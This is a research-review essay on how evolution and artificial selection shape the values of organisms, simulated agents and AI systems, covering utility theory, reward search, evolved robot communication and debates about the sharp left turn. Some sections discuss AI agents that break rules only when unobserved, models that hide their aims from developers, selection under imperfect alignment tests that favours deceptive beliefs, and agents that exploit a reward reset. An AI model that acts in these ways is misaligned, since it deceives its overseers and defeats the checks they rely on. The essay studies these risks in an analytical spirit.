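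If evolution selects for offspring, it's odd that people want so many other things. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why we care about food for its own sake, and not just as a means to having children. They argue that the relevant information is divided between ancestral experience and the individual. Over many generations, natural selection can build in the fact that food is good for survival, but only the individual can find out where food is today.

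One of their examples turns this into arithmetic. Let x be an action, such as how much to eat. The best amount is uncertain, and fitness falls with the square of the distance from it. Ancestral experience suggests an amount a, local information suggests t, and λ is the share of the total precision that belongs to ancestral experience. The best choice is then λa + (1 − λ)t. An individual who wanted only offspring, and didn't know a, would choose t. But one with the utility function

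U = offspring − (λ/(1 − λ)) (x − a)²

makes the best choice without knowing why. The second term is a taste, and it gets stronger as ancestral experience becomes more reliable than local information.

Take a = 10, t = 6 and λ = 3/4. The individual who wants only offspring chooses 6, while the one with the taste chooses 9, which is the best choice given all the information. Suppose conditions change so that the best amount is 4 and local information correctly suggests 4. The individual with the taste still chooses 8.5. Rayo and Robson acknowledge that the mechanism may no longer serve fitness in modern conditions. They mention contraception and note that fertility fell as incomes rose.

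In this model, an agent that wants something other than offspring is the best available design for the conditions in which it evolved, so the gap between its values and fitness does not mean that selection was weak. The model assumes, however, that selection has had time to find the best utility function. If a designer could tell the agent what ancestral experience had established, the designer would not need to give it a desire for anything other than offspring.

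Genes may also be unable to create a wish for offspring directly. Turner (2022) argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that a genome can attach reactions to sensory signals but not to most learned concepts. Signals from the retina arrive at a predictable place, so genes could build a crude detector for cute faces that triggers a reward. But a concept such as death or family forms during a person's life, so genes can't specify in advance which brain cells will encode it.

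Turner considers whether concepts such as that of a person always form in roughly the same place in the brain. People who are blind from birth have differently organised brains, so a circuit wired to the usual place would miss the concept, and they would lose whatever concern for others depended on that circuit. He concludes that the circuit probably doesn't exist, and puts the chance that genes have direct access to several interesting mental events at about 3%.

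Commenters on the essay proposed two ways around the obstacle. Evolution could have connected newer parts of the brain to hunger and other bodily signals, which already summarise complicated conditions. Or a crude inborn detector could guide learning at a critical stage until a learned concept takes over, as in imprinting, where a young animal attaches to a parent. The second route would let genes install a sophisticated value, but through a stand-in that can attach to the wrong thing, much as the lamp stood in for the nest.

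*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics, the study of how genes contribute to differences between people, to criticise Turner's and Pope's theory of values. Heritable differences in values don't by themselves refute the theory, because genes could produce these differences by changing the strength of a simple reward, without locating any concept.

Pope concludes more broadly that human evolution is a poor guide to how machine training shapes values. Evolution acted on genes, which specified the brain's learning process and reward circuits, and each person's values then formed through learning. Gradient descent, by contrast, changes the decision-making network itself. Pope thinks machine training is better compared to learning within one human lifetime. That comparison also has more evidence to draw on, since there are billions of people but only one case of human evolution.

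He adds that evolution could not select for valuing genetic fitness, because no ancestral human had the concept. No one valued it more than anyone else, and selection can't act on a trait that doesn't vary.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also disputes the usual reading of contraception, that evolution trained people in one environment and their values then failed in another. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in AI abilities that outpaces safety methods.) Pope objects that a modern person's brain learned everything it knows in the modern environment. Ancestral and modern humans are two separate training runs, so a difference between them doesn't show a trained system failing in new conditions.

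Pope's preferred comparison, with how people form values, is only partly reassuring. People usually come to value the kinds of things they have found rewarding, and Pope expects someone who loves dogs to go on wanting dogs to exist even if they became very powerful. But he also says most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward if it killed a family member. Their values differ from the signal that trained them, and the difference shows up in a situation they have never met. The refusal protects the family member, but it also means that the person who designed the reward would not have got what it was meant to produce.

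Other writers disagree about how badly human evolution failed, if at all. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that evolution succeeded by its own measure, because human intelligence enormously increased our numbers. *The evolution argument sucks* adds that most people do want a future with many people like themselves in it. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* replies that people regularly give up genetic fitness for other things they value. These claims are compatible, because the first is about the number of descendants and the last is about what individuals choose.

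*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that being able to explain one episode in human history is no reason to stop using evolution as evidence. That standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. This objection seems right, but the four-step argument depends very little on human evolution. Even *The evolution argument sucks* accepts that selecting things by a criterion can produce things whose goal is not to fulfil it. A passage in *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* adds the worry that rerunning evolution under similar pressures could produce different sets of values with similar fitness, or even similar behaviour. Fully pursuing one set might be terrible by the standards of the others.

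How closely a genetic algorithm resembles human evolution depends on what the robot's genome encodes. If the genome lists connection strengths and the network doesn't learn, selection acts directly on the network that controls the robot, and Pope's distinction applies. If the genome encodes a reward function used to train the robot, the process has two levels and is much closer to human evolution.

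### Selfish machines or domesticated ones

Hendrycks thinks natural selection will favour selfish AI agents. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps an agent spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends this. His claim is stronger than the four-step argument's conclusion that selection may fail to fix the right value.

Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three, because developers build different versions, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that succeed. Hendrycks then compares an agent with the rule "don't break the law" to one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it won't be caught. It does better when an undetected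 crime would be advantageous, so competing companies will tend to adopt agents like it.

In Kimura's formula, the selection coefficient s is then positive for the wrong value. Hendrycks expects tests to reduce this advantage but not remove it. He says that human societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations, and that both survive because people restrain themselves when they might be caught.

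Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals. The result depends on who controls reproduction. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and they often choose not to breed aggressive ones. AI developers likewise decide which systems to copy, and GPT-4 did not produce its own successor by competing in the wild. Commercial competition need not change this. Airlines compete hard, but flying became safer because passengers and regulators demanded safety.

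Domestication does not guarantee safety. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army may want lethal machines. Breeding can also go wrong when nobody understands the mechanism, as when a dormant gene became active again and made cultivated potatoes poisonous.

An intelligent agent might work out what its breeders want and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent would do this, but object that the argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Natural selection could produce that selfishness only if the trait built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

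This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't answer the four-step argument. An unintended value can spread by chance or alongside a useful skill, even if selfishness was never an advantage. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside because natural selection would not be the cause.

Dogs may also be a favourable example, because people observe them in ordinary life for years. Breeders can still stop breeding from a dog that attacks its owner at the age of five. AI developers usually choose which model to build on after a much shorter period of testing. Continuing selection while agents are in use would make the two cases more alike, provided that someone notices the harm and can still withdraw the agent.

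Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks' conclusion under one condition. If AI systems "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money, natural selection could well make them selfish and dangerous. (They think very intelligent systems might direct their own development instead.)

### Breeding models with an alignment test

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, April 2026) uses a simulation to examine what happens when people control which AI models reproduce but choose them with an imperfect test. Each model is represented as a collection of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers. The true value is how much good or harm the belief does in use, and the alignment signal is how good it makes the model look in a test. A belief with a negative true value and a positive signal counts as deceptive,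 although nothing in the simulation intends to deceive.

A test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's fitness is the average signal of those beliefs across the questions. Roulette-wheel selection then fills the next generation. True value affects reproduction only through its correlation with the signal, ρ. In the basic version, both numbers come from normal distributions centred on zero, so the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

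1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

This is 25% when the test is uninformative (ρ = 0), 10% when ρ = 0.8, and zero when the test is perfect.

Eicher ran 50 simulations for each setting. With ρ = 0, deceptive beliefs rose from 25% to 35% of the total. Selection had removed many beliefs with negative signals, and about half of the beliefs with positive signals were harmful. Average true value stayed close to zero. With a perfect test, it reached 0.40 and no deceptive beliefs remained. Stronger selection reached nearly the same final result sooner.

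The next version drew beliefs from three clusters, one of which was harmful but looked just as good in tests as the beneficial one. When that cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, 32% of beliefs at the end were deceptive. Eicher finds this troubling, but selection may not explain the whole increase. The average belief in the neutral cluster had a true value of only 0.1 and a signal of 0.2, so some "neutral" beliefs also counted as deceptive.

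Adding mutation, which replaced some beliefs with random ones, had the clearest effect. Under strong selection, it raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. But with mutation, true value fell from −0.058 under the weakest selection to −0.083 under the strongest, so the models became, if anything, slightly more harmful.

Eicher then tried improving the tests. Revising the questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself, and average true value fell by 0.060. Gradually raising ρ, to model evaluators getting better at telling good beliefs from bad, cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both changes with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122, while test scores stayed about the same. Eicher concludes that fitness improved too, but the change was not significant in the paper's statistical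 test. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it's unclear which of them were needed for the combined result.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Beliefs don't interact, every evaluator uses the same criteria, and Eicher assigned the true values instead of measuring what any real AI model does. Harm in use never reduces a model's chance of reproducing, which leaves out the feedback that dog breeders get. Eicher suggests adding a penalty for very harmful beliefs in future work. The evaluators also improved only because the program raised ρ. A real developer would need to find a test that tracks true value more closely, and some way other than the test score to tell that it did.

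## Experiments that evolved rewards and helping

In some experiments, the genome encodes a reward function, and researchers look at which reward functions selection keeps. Each agent learns during its lifetime to collect more reward. Successful agents leave offspring, which inherit a mutated copy of the reward function but usually have to learn their behaviour from scratch.

A reward function is much easier to read than a network, since it may consist of only four numbers, one of which is the reward for eating. But it is only indirect evidence of what the agent aims at, because an agent can learn to aim at something other than its reward, like the people in Pope's example who would refuse to press the reward button.

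### Agents born with goals

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, put simulated agents on a grid with food, predators and hiding places. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe how the agents worked. Each had two neural networks. The evaluation network used fixed weights from the genome to score how good the agent's situation was. The action network chose the agent's moves, and its starting weights also came from the genome. After each move, the agent adjusted the action network using the difference between its new score and the previous one.

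Ackley and Littman used no fitness function. Agents that ate enough could reproduce, and those that starved or met a predator died. They measured how long populations took to go extinct. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest, those that only learned lasted nearly as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. This comparison is stronger evidence for the value of learning than for the value of evolved goals.

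Early in a run, the genes for evaluating food varied little across the population, while those for the agents' starting behaviour towards food varied more. Later, this reversed. Ackley and Littman's explanation is that early agents had to value food in order to learn to approach it, so selection preserved the genes for valuing it. Once agents were born approaching food, they no longer needed those genes, and mutations could change them. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed this effect or measured its strength.

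If the explanation is right, the population kept approaching food while the goal that had first produced this behaviour decayed, so watching the behaviour alone would not have revealed the decay.

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, point out that a good evaluation network was easy to evolve in this experiment because its inputs included the agent's health and energy, which determined whether the agent died or reproduced. Batali and Grundy gave their own agents less help. Their worlds had sixteen states, and an agent saw only the state's number in binary. In one world, each of the four actions flipped one of the four digits. A state was worth +1 if its number had two 1s, −1 if it had three or four, and 0 otherwise.

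In some of these worlds, agents evolved evaluations accurate enough to guide their learning. The evaluations also contained systematic distortions, which often improved behaviour.

### Why the best reward is not fitness

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, offer a general explanation of why a distorted reward can be better than an accurate one. They define the optimal reward function for a given learner as

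r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all r in R

Here R is the set of reward functions the learner could have, h is the history of one lifetime spent learning with reward r, and F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime. The expectation E averages over the environments the learner might face and over chance events in its lifetime. Because R includes a reward that copies fitness, the optimal reward does at least as well as that one and can do much better.

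In one of their experiments, an agent lived for 10,000 steps on a three-by-three grid made of three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and the agent could see it only from the same square. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms eaten.

The reward had two parts. The agent received the first when it had just eaten. The second was 1 − 1/c, where c was the number of steps since the agent had last taken the same action in the same state, so it was larger for actions the agent hadn't taken recently.

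| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on variety | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Copy of fitness | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating worms ate about one in its lifetime. It planned its moves with a model that treated its current observation as complete information, so the model kept predicting food where the agent had already eaten it, and the agent got stuck. The best reward function gave 0.89 for repeating an action after ten steps, six times as much as for eating. The agent with this reward found worms because it kept searching the corridors systematically.

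In another experiment, two boxes contained food only during the second half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes more rewarding than most other things a hungry agent could do. The agent opened the boxes even while they were empty, so it had learned to reach and open them by the time food appeared.

Singh and colleagues explain that a good reward compensates for the learner's limits, such as a short life or incomplete senses. If an agent had unlimited time to learn in a stable world that it could fully observe, a reward that simply copied fitness would be enough. Rayo and Robson reached a similar conclusion about human tastes. Singh and colleagues found their rewards by testing candidates almost exhaustively, without a genetic algorithm, so their results show which rewards selection would favour, but not whether evolution would find them.

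The worm-eating agent chooses each action by planning for maximum reward, so there is little doubt that it aims mostly for variety. It would still be well rewarded for wandering around a larger grid with no worms.

This is worse for a designer than two values that earn the same score. The designer wants worms and selects only on worms, but the agent that values worms scores 1 and the agent that mostly values something else scores 409. Stronger selection would only remove the agent with the intended value sooner.

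### Rewards that evolved through birth and death

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, let rewards evolve without computing a fitness score. Their agents were simulated discs that gained energy by eating and lost it by moving and by staying alive. Agents with more energy were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Each newborn inherited reward weights for eating and moving, with mutations, and started with a random network that it trained by reinforcement learning. A run lasted 300 to 400 generations.

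The reward weights started near zero, and the reward for food became positive in nearly all agents in all five runs. The reward for moving became slightly negative in three runs, which makes sense because moving costs energy, and strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for moving helps a newborn agent explore before it has found any food, though it may waste energy later in life.

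Kanagawa and Doya then added poisonous food, which reduced the agents' energy and which the agents could tell apart from normal food. In most runs, the agents evolved a positive reward for eating the poison, but they had a larger reward for normal food and survived. When Kanagawa and Doya added poor food, which gave a fifth of the normal energy, the reward for it ranged from negative to positive. They conclude that selection firmly set only the most important reward. One would expect this from Kimura's formula when an error reduces fitness only slightly, although they didn't measure how much a positive reward for poison reduced an agent's number of offspring.

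In Kanagawa and Doya (2025), *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, two species evolved together. Each animal inherited four weights, for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators. A negative weight for seeing predators trains a prey animal to avoid them, and Kanagawa and Doya call this fear. (The word describes the sign of a number here. It doesn't imply that the simulated prey felt anything.)

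Most prey evolved a fear of predators in three of the five standard runs. In the other two, most prey evolved a liking for predators. These prey also evolved a strong liking for each other, and Kanagawa and Doya suspect that living in groups reduced each animal's need to flee. The predators in the same two runs evolved almost no reward for seeing prey, perhaps because the prey came to them.

In one of the runs in which fear won, the prey split about halfway through into two lineages that lived in the same population. One mostly liked predators and lived in larger groups, while the other feared them, was more often alone and turned away more sharply when a predator was close. The fearful lineage outnumbered the other towards the end. These measurements link the inherited weights to what the animals learned to do.

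Stronger predators produced stronger fear, but stationary dangers did not produce fear. In a separate experiment, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with pits that took 10 units of energy from an agent per collision, while each item of food gave 1. Agents evolved to like the pits in all five reported runs, which exclude two runs in which the agents died out. Food tended to collect around the pits, so agents attracted to them found more to eat, but many agents died there.

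In these worlds, a liking for pits among agents and a liking for predators among prey both persisted for many generations, although a designer who built in either preference would seem to have made a mistake. Five runs that differed only in their random numbers produced two opposite attitudes to the same predator, which gives some support to the worry that rerunning evolution could produce different values.

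### A searched reward and a free reset

Engineers who search for a reward usually have a particular task in mind and hope the reward will also work in situations the search left out. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether it does by giving agents a new task and then a new way to cheat. Metoyer published the protocol and the planned tests before starting the search, so the main results were not selected afterwards.

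The agents lived in small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each had four needs, which it could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or toggling (changing the state of a door, or opening a box). A need h starts each episode at 0.5 and stays between 0 and 1. It rises by a refill rate at every step and falls by a set relief when its event occurs. The agent's total drive is

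V = Σ w h²

where each need has its own weight w. The reward at each step is the amount by which V has fallen, and the agent gets it in addition to the task's own reward. Four needs with a weight, a relief and a refill rate each give twelve parameters.

Metoyer searched these parameters with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also learns which combinations of changes tend to work. Metoyer tested 120 reward functions from this search and another 120 from a random search, using each to train six new agents, three on each of two tasks. A reward's fitness was the agents' average success rate throughout training, which favoured rewards that led to faster learning. Metoyer then used each of the top three rewards from each search to train 20 more agents, bringing the total to 1,560 training runs.

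In the retests, all three random-search finalists scored higher than all three CMA-ES finalists, reversing the order from the search. The CMA-ES finalists' scores fell from 0.676–0.707 to 0.497–0.596, while the random-search finalists' scores rose from 0.510–0.610 to 0.619–0.632. Picking winners from noisy scores would explain why the CMA-ES scores fell, but not why the random-search scores rose. Metoyer notes that the retests used different random seeds, which may have been easier or harder.

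Random search may have done as well as selection because the problem was simple. Metoyer suggests that most of the benefit came from four yes-or-no choices: whether picking up and toggling each had a positive weight, and whether the need for each action stayed empty once relieved. About one random candidate in 16 gets all four right. If this is correct, selection had to supply only about four bits of information.

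The best reward from each search was then used to train 20 new agents on each task, including one that neither search had used. The table shows the average success rate over training.

| Reward added to the task's own | Training task 1 (DoorKey) | Training task 2 (UnlockPickup) | Held-out task (KeyCorridor) | Agents that solved the held-out task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
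| Bonus for novelty | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Best from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Best from CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Designed by hand | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The CMA-ES reward clearly helped on a task it was not evolved on, but a reward that Metoyer had designed by hand for an earlier paper did much better. For that task, Metoyer had set the hand-designed reward to respond only to picking up a key and to opening the door that was locked at the start. On UnlockPickup, where it responded to any pickup and any door, it did much worse than the CMA-ES reward.

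The held-out task has several doors. Metoyer's untested explanation is that the searched reward is given only for the first door of any kind, so an agent may collect it before reaching the locked one. The hand-designed reward still gives the agent an incentive to reach the locked door. The needs in the hand-designed reward also refill, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from targeting the events that mattered.

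For the cheating test, Metoyer went back to DoorKey, one of the training tasks. The agents had an action that normally did nothing. Metoyer changed it to set all four needs to zero. The weights of the CMA-ES reward were 0.554, 0.632, 0.966 and 0.406, so with every need at 0.5, the starting drive was

V = 0.25 × (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) = 0.64

V cannot go below zero when all the weights are positive, and any refill lowers the agent's reward, so 0.64 is also the most an agent can get from its needs in a whole episode. Normally it gets this reward in parts, as it explores, picks up the key and opens the door, and these smaller rewards guide it through the task. With the reset, it could get the full 0.64 on its first step.

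Metoyer trained 20 new agents with the reset and 20 without it. Average success was 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it, and the number of agents that solved the task fell from 20 to 4. The 0.136 average is also below the 0.286 that agents reached on the task's own reward alone, though those agents had different random seeds. The failing agents collected slightly more reward from their needs, an average of 0.637 per episode against 0.592 for the agents that learned the task.

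The evidence that these agents came to value the button is weak. Late in training they pressed it on 7.9% of steps, while an agent choosing among its seven actions at random would press it on 14.3%. Their behaviour was still fairly random in general. The reset probably did harm mainly by removing the instalments from which the other agents had learned what to do.

Metoyer concludes that "a selection environment can only select against failures it contains". Including a reset in the search might have helped, because the twelve parameters allow rewards that would not favor resetting. For example, weights of 0.6 for picking up, 0.4 for toggling, −1 for dropping and 0 for new views give a starting drive of zero, so a reset on the first step would bring no reward. Nobody has tested whether the tasks could still be learned with such a reward.

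### Objectives with no task to serve

Metoyer judged a reward by whether it helped agents open doors and fetch things. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, removed that outside standard. Their system evolves a population of objectives, each paired with a controller trained on it. An objective is a short program that computes a reward. The environments include a card table and simulated bodies such as a one-legged hopper and a running "cheetah".

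The system tests every controller on every objective, and an objective survives if its own controller gets the highest score on it and also beats random behaviour. If a controller trained for high hops scores 10 on its own objective, but one trained to leap forward scores 12 on it, the high-hopping objective dies out along with its controller. An objective that no controller can learn also dies out, because its controller does no better than random behaviour.

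Language models write the new objectives. One, the Planner, uses the table of scores to choose parents and describes a new behaviour in words. Another turns the description into code. After the Planner described a "high-speed coordinated backward gallop", the cheetah learned to run backwards.

The final populations averaged 0.38 across four environments on a measure of how differently their controllers scored on the objectives, compared with 0.22 without the Planner. Bolouri and colleagues also trained a program to switch between 15 of the evolved controllers on ten card tasks that had not been used in evolution. After 10,000 practice episodes, the program won about 62% of its comparisons with controllers trained from scratch on those tasks for 20,000 episodes.

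The survival rule does not favour objectives that people would endorse. Running backwards is as good as running forwards if a controller can learn it and no rival does it better. The overall direction has to come from the first objectives, the language models and what is easy to learn in the environment. Bolouri and colleagues warn that the method could produce unintended goals outside a controlled simulation.

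The table of scores shows that the controllers behave differently, but it shows less about what goals they learned, because each controller was tested on its objective in the environment where it had trained. The backward-running cheetah may have learned to seek backward motion or just to repeat a pattern of leg movements. Testing it with a different body or on different ground might show which.

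### Robots that share food

Researchers have also evolved conduct that people would normally explain by an agent's values, such as helping others at a cost. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours such helping. A gene for it spreads if

rb > c

where c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipients gain, and r is their relatedness to the helper. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipients are than average members of the population to carry the same gene. It is 0 in a randomly assembled group and 1 in a group of clones.

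Suppose a robot brings home a food item and can either keep it, for 1 point, or share it, which gives the other robots in its group 3 points between them. Then c = 1 and b = 3. Sharing spreads when relatedness r is 0.5, because rb is 1.5 and exceeds c, but disappears when r is 0.25, because rb is then 0.75. The threshold is r = c/b, or one third.

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule on simulated foraging robots in groups of eight. A robot that collected food could keep the benefit or share it with its group. The researchers set the costs, the benefits and the relatedness of group members, then let the populations evolve for hundreds of generations. In every case, Hamilton's rule accurately predicted the minimum relatedness at which sharing evolved. The test was demanding because the genes were connection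 strengths in neural networks, whose effects depend on one another.

If an experimenter builds each team from copies of one genome, relatedness (r) is 1, and sharing evolves whenever the group gains more from it than the sharing robot loses. But the experiment measured how often robots shared, and biologists define altruism by its effects on fitness, whatever the motive. A robot that always shares may not respond when another robot needs a push. It also doesn't need to recognise its relatives, so if someone moved it into a group of strangers, it and its descendants would keep sharing until selection removed them.

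### Signals that help and signals that mislead

Relatedness also affects how communication evolves. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved robots that looked for food in an arena that also contained poison. The robots could emit blue light that others could see. Useful signals evolved readily when the robots in a colony were genetically similar and selection acted on whole colonies. When the robots were unrelated and selection acted on individuals, misleading signals evolved, with robots tending to light up away from the food while others were still attracted to the light, and colony performance dropped.

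Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*, traced how robots evolved to conceal food from each other. The robots first evolved to find food while flashing at random. Because they gathered at the food, the light was brightest there, and others could use it as a guide. Crowding lowered the robots' scores, so selection then favoured those that flashed less near food. The robots never completely stopped giving information away. As the light became a poorer guide, concealing the food brought less advantage, so selection for concealment weakened.

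As with Ofria's digital organisms, none of this requires an intention to mislead. An agent that aimed to mislead would probably change its signals within its own lifetime if its rivals learned to avoid the light. These experiments tracked changes over generations, which selection is enough to explain.

Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, studied pairs of robots with no conflict of interest. Two simulated e-puck robots shared a genome and a fitness score, which was the fraction of time they spent on a patch of food. They could detect the patch only by driving over it. Each could send a signal with no content, but the other could detect its direction.

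Three runs evolved controllers with different habits but almost equal scores. Montes-Gonzalez tested the best controller from each run with the signal working, with it switched off, and with its apparent direction scrambled.

| Run | Signals while on food | Signals while off food | Score with signal | Signal off | Direction scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 1% | 0.588 | 0.460 | 0.353 |
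| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.566 |
| 3 | 83% | nearly 100% | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.203 |
| With a compass | 0% | 0% | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0.928 |

In run 1, the signal in effect meant "food here". In run 2 the robots searched alone, and in run 3 the signal worked as a beacon that was almost always on. In a separate run, Montes-Gonzalez gave the robots a compass that pointed to the food, and signalling died out by generation 90 because it no longer gave the other robot any new information.

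In further runs in a larger arena, robots that signalled over food scored 0.551, those that never signalled scored 0.387, and those with a beacon scored 0.229. There was only one run of each habit, so these results can't show how often each one evolves.

The scrambling test shows that the receiving robot used the signal's direction, but not whether the sender was trying to help. In run 1, each robot spent about 59% of its time on the food, and both were there together for at least 44% of the time. Each robot's partner was therefore present for about three quarters of its time on the food. Since each robot signalled for 96% of its time there, it must have kept signalling when its partner was already on the food. That looks more like a fixed response to dark floor than an attempt to help. However, signalling carried no penalty, so a robot that was trying to help would also have had no reason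 to stop.

Montes-Gonzalez also tried adding built-in reflexes, including one that steered away from obstacles. This reflex treated the partner as an obstacle, and robots with built-in reflexes scored lower. In three further runs, the genome set the strength of the reflexes, and selection weakened the avoidance reflex every time, from 0.9 to between 0.53 and 0.79. These robots still averaged only 0.362, compared with 0.587 for robots without reflexes. A designer who adds a safety reflex by hand can expect selection to weaken it if it lowers fitness and the genome can change it. To preserve the reflex, the designer would have to keep its strength out of the genome or penalize collisions in the fitness function.
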